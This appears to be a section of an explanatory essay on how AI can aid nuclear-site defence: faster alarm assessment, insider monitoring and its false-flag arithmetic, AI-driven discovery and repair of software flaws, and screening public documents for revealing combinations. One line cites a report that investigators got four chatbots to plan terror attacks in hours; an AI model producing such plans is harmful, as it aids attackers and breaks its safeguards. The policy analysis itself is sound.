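An alarm inside a site comes early enough to be useful. Animals and bad weather can set off a fence sensor, and someone has to check each time. AI that analyses camera images could pick out a person and show the guards where to look. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Insider Threat* (Baweja, Barr and Murphy, 2025) lists video analysis, automated screening at checkpoints and robot patrols among the possible uses of AI in nuclear security, and notes that software can watch day and night without tiring. The paper is a review of published work, not a field trial, so the evidence for these uses is weaker than the evidence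 for radiation detectors.

Checking alarms faster could help guards arrive in time. In the earlier timing example, they needed 300 seconds to arrive, and an attacker with a very good plan finished in 280. Suppose that 60 of those 300 seconds went on working out what had caused the alarm, and that AI cuts this to 10. The guards would then arrive after 250 seconds, 30 seconds before the attacker would have finished, without any change to the barriers.

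AI could also reduce the harm from neglected alarms. In the earlier example with two sensors, protection fell from 0.88 to 0.44 when staff dismissed half of the real alarms. If better filtering led them to act on nine in ten, protection would recover to 0.98 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.79. But if the filter discarded one real alarm in ten before anyone saw it, protection would be about 0.71. Software that ranks alarms by urgency would therefore be safer than software that deletes them.

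The premise that AI does little for physical defence is therefore too broad. AI can improve detection and speed up the response, but it doesn't slow attackers down or make guards more likely to win a fight. Much of the benefit depends on ordinary maintenance, such as repairing the cameras whose images AI analyses.

The software also has weaknesses. Baweja and colleagues cite a large body of evidence that people rely on AI systems even when the output is wrong. Many systems provide no explanation for their results, so a guard may be unable to tell a real warning from a false one. Every connected system gives hackers another target. Lackner and Zarka add that an operator has to trust the source of the training data as well as the equipment supplier, and that sensitive information passing through an AI system could leak.

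These problems are reasons to test defensive AI carefully before installing it, which takes time. Baweja and colleagues report that regulators in Canada, Britain and the United States have worked together on AI in nuclear settings, but standards are still developing. So even where AI is equally useful to both sides, defenders will probably benefit from it later than attackers.

### Monitoring staff

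Insiders are an obvious subject for AI monitoring. According to a study that Baweja and colleagues quote, insiders committed or helped with virtually every nuclear theft whose circumstances are known. Signs of trouble may also be scattered across systems such as door records, computer logs and nuclear material accounts, where no one person would see them together.

The software usually learns what is normal and flags departures from it, such as an employee entering an unusual area at an unusual hour or a movement of material that doesn't match the accounts. Other systems search background records for signs of risk, or check for fatigue and intoxication. Checks on the material accounts seem the most promising, because they compare records with other records and don't depend on guessing what someone intends.

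Predicting intentions is much harder. There have been few known insider attacks, so developers have little data for training or testing their software. Baweja and colleagues warn that performance has to be judged by substitute measures, which may not carry over to real cases. A system could do well at finding simulated insiders and still miss a real one who behaves differently.

Rare events cause the same problem here as at a border. At a hypothetical site with 2,000 employees, software checks each employee on 250 days a year and wrongly flags one check in 1,000. It makes half a million checks a year and produces about 500 false flags. If one employee is planning a theft and the software flags that person once, security staff have to find the one correct flag among 501. Continuous monitoring gives the software more chances to detect a planned theft, but it also produces more false flags.

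An employee could lose their job because of a monitoring mistake, which is more serious than the truck delay caused by a mistake at a border. Baweja and colleagues also worry about bias against particular groups and about the large stores of personal data that such monitoring needs. Anyone trying to recruit or blackmail an employee might want that data. Heavy surveillance might also weaken an existing defence, because employees may be less willing to report a suspicious approach if they think an automated system will treat them as suspects.

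Baweja and colleagues conclude that AI should support, not replace, human decisions about insiders. An AI flag offers protection only if someone investigates in time, withdraws access or sends guards. The two-person rule, by contrast, can obstruct a dishonest employee even when no one suspects them.

AI may be more useful for checking identities and documents. Baweja and colleagues say that these systems build on established commercial products and have a clearer path to deployment. Lackner and Zarka suggest that AI could also help detect deepfakes and false credentials in the nuclear supply chain. This would directly counter one of the ways AI helps attackers, though forgers can use the same tools to improve their fakes.

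### Finding and repairing software flaws

The case for defensive AI is strongest in computer security, because AI can do the work there as well as advise on it. An unnamed official told the Associated Press that Anthropic's Mythos model found flaws in highly sensitive government computer systems during a 2026 test with US intelligence agencies (*Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*). If specialists had already protected these systems carefully, finding them was a considerable achievement. The result also suggests that an attacker with a similar model and access to the systems might have found some of the same flaws.

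Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's audits of information technology and cybersecurity, concludes that defenders have little choice but to "use agentic AI to fight agentic AI," as he told Cybernews in *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours*. Joyce (2026), who leads Google's threat intelligence group, told a congressional subcommittee that Google already uses AI to strengthen its cyberdefence. Walsh also remarked that a chatbot can't go to the shop for an attacker. Although AI agents can rewrite faulty programs for defenders, they can't do physical work such as rebuilding a wall.

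Finding a flaw helps the defender only if someone repairs it. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, the defender repairs every flaw it finds. If a system has ten flaws, the attacker then has an average of 1.6 usable flaws whether each side finds two or eight. But if AI raises the number each side finds from two to eight and the defender has time to repair only two, the attacker has an average of 8 × (10 − 2)/10, or 6.4, usable flaws, four times as many as before AI.

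A nuclear plant could easily find software flaws faster than it can repair them. Engineers can replace software on an office computer quickly, but they have to test a change to a control system to make sure it doesn't create a safety problem. AI may speed up some of that testing too. Until it does, a plant that buys a tool for finding flaws also needs more people to repair them, and has to guard the list of unrepaired flaws closely. Good repairs can keep existing detection working by protecting the computers behind alarms and access controls, but they don't add physical barriers to slow an intruder.

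### Searching the public record before an attacker does

Defenders can also use AI to look for sensitive conclusions that could be drawn from public documents. A regulator or operator has a clear advantage over an outsider because it can tell which of the model's guesses are right.

There is little public evidence that nuclear regulators use AI to screen documents before release. The NRC's *How We Are Using AI*, last updated in January 2026, lists four uses, including searching and drafting text and doing routine office work. None of them is document screening. However, the list leaves out classified and sensitive uses, which would probably include searching for security weaknesses.

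Declassification, the review of old secrets for release, shows what AI can do with one document at a time. The US State Department trained a model on its reviewers' past decisions and used it on diplomatic cables from 1997. The model was 97 percent accurate in deciding whether to declassify a record, according to ExecutiveGov's *Eric Stein Says State Department Used AI, Machine Learning in Declassification Pilot*, and people took part throughout the review. Newer models should be better at context. Earlier ones struggled to tell a farm document about a "kiloton of grain" from a military one about nuclear weapons, an example from an official quoted by Federal News Network.

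A model that judged 97 percent of documents correctly would still make many mistakes in a large collection. If the NRC released 300 documents a day, the model would get nine wrong every day. Sometimes it would flag harmless documents for withholding, which would worry the campaigners who already think the agency keeps too much from the public.

The greater difficulty is aggregation, because human reviewers judged documents one by one and a model can't learn from their decisions to recognise combinations they never noticed. A language model would have to find these combinations itself, and specialists would have to check the results against what they know about the site. This is slow, but much faster than reading three million documents.

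When such a search finds a revealing combination in documents that people have already copied, the operator can still change the site, as Reyes proposed, perhaps by strengthening a barrier or moving a guard post. Only changing the site delays attackers or speeds up the response.
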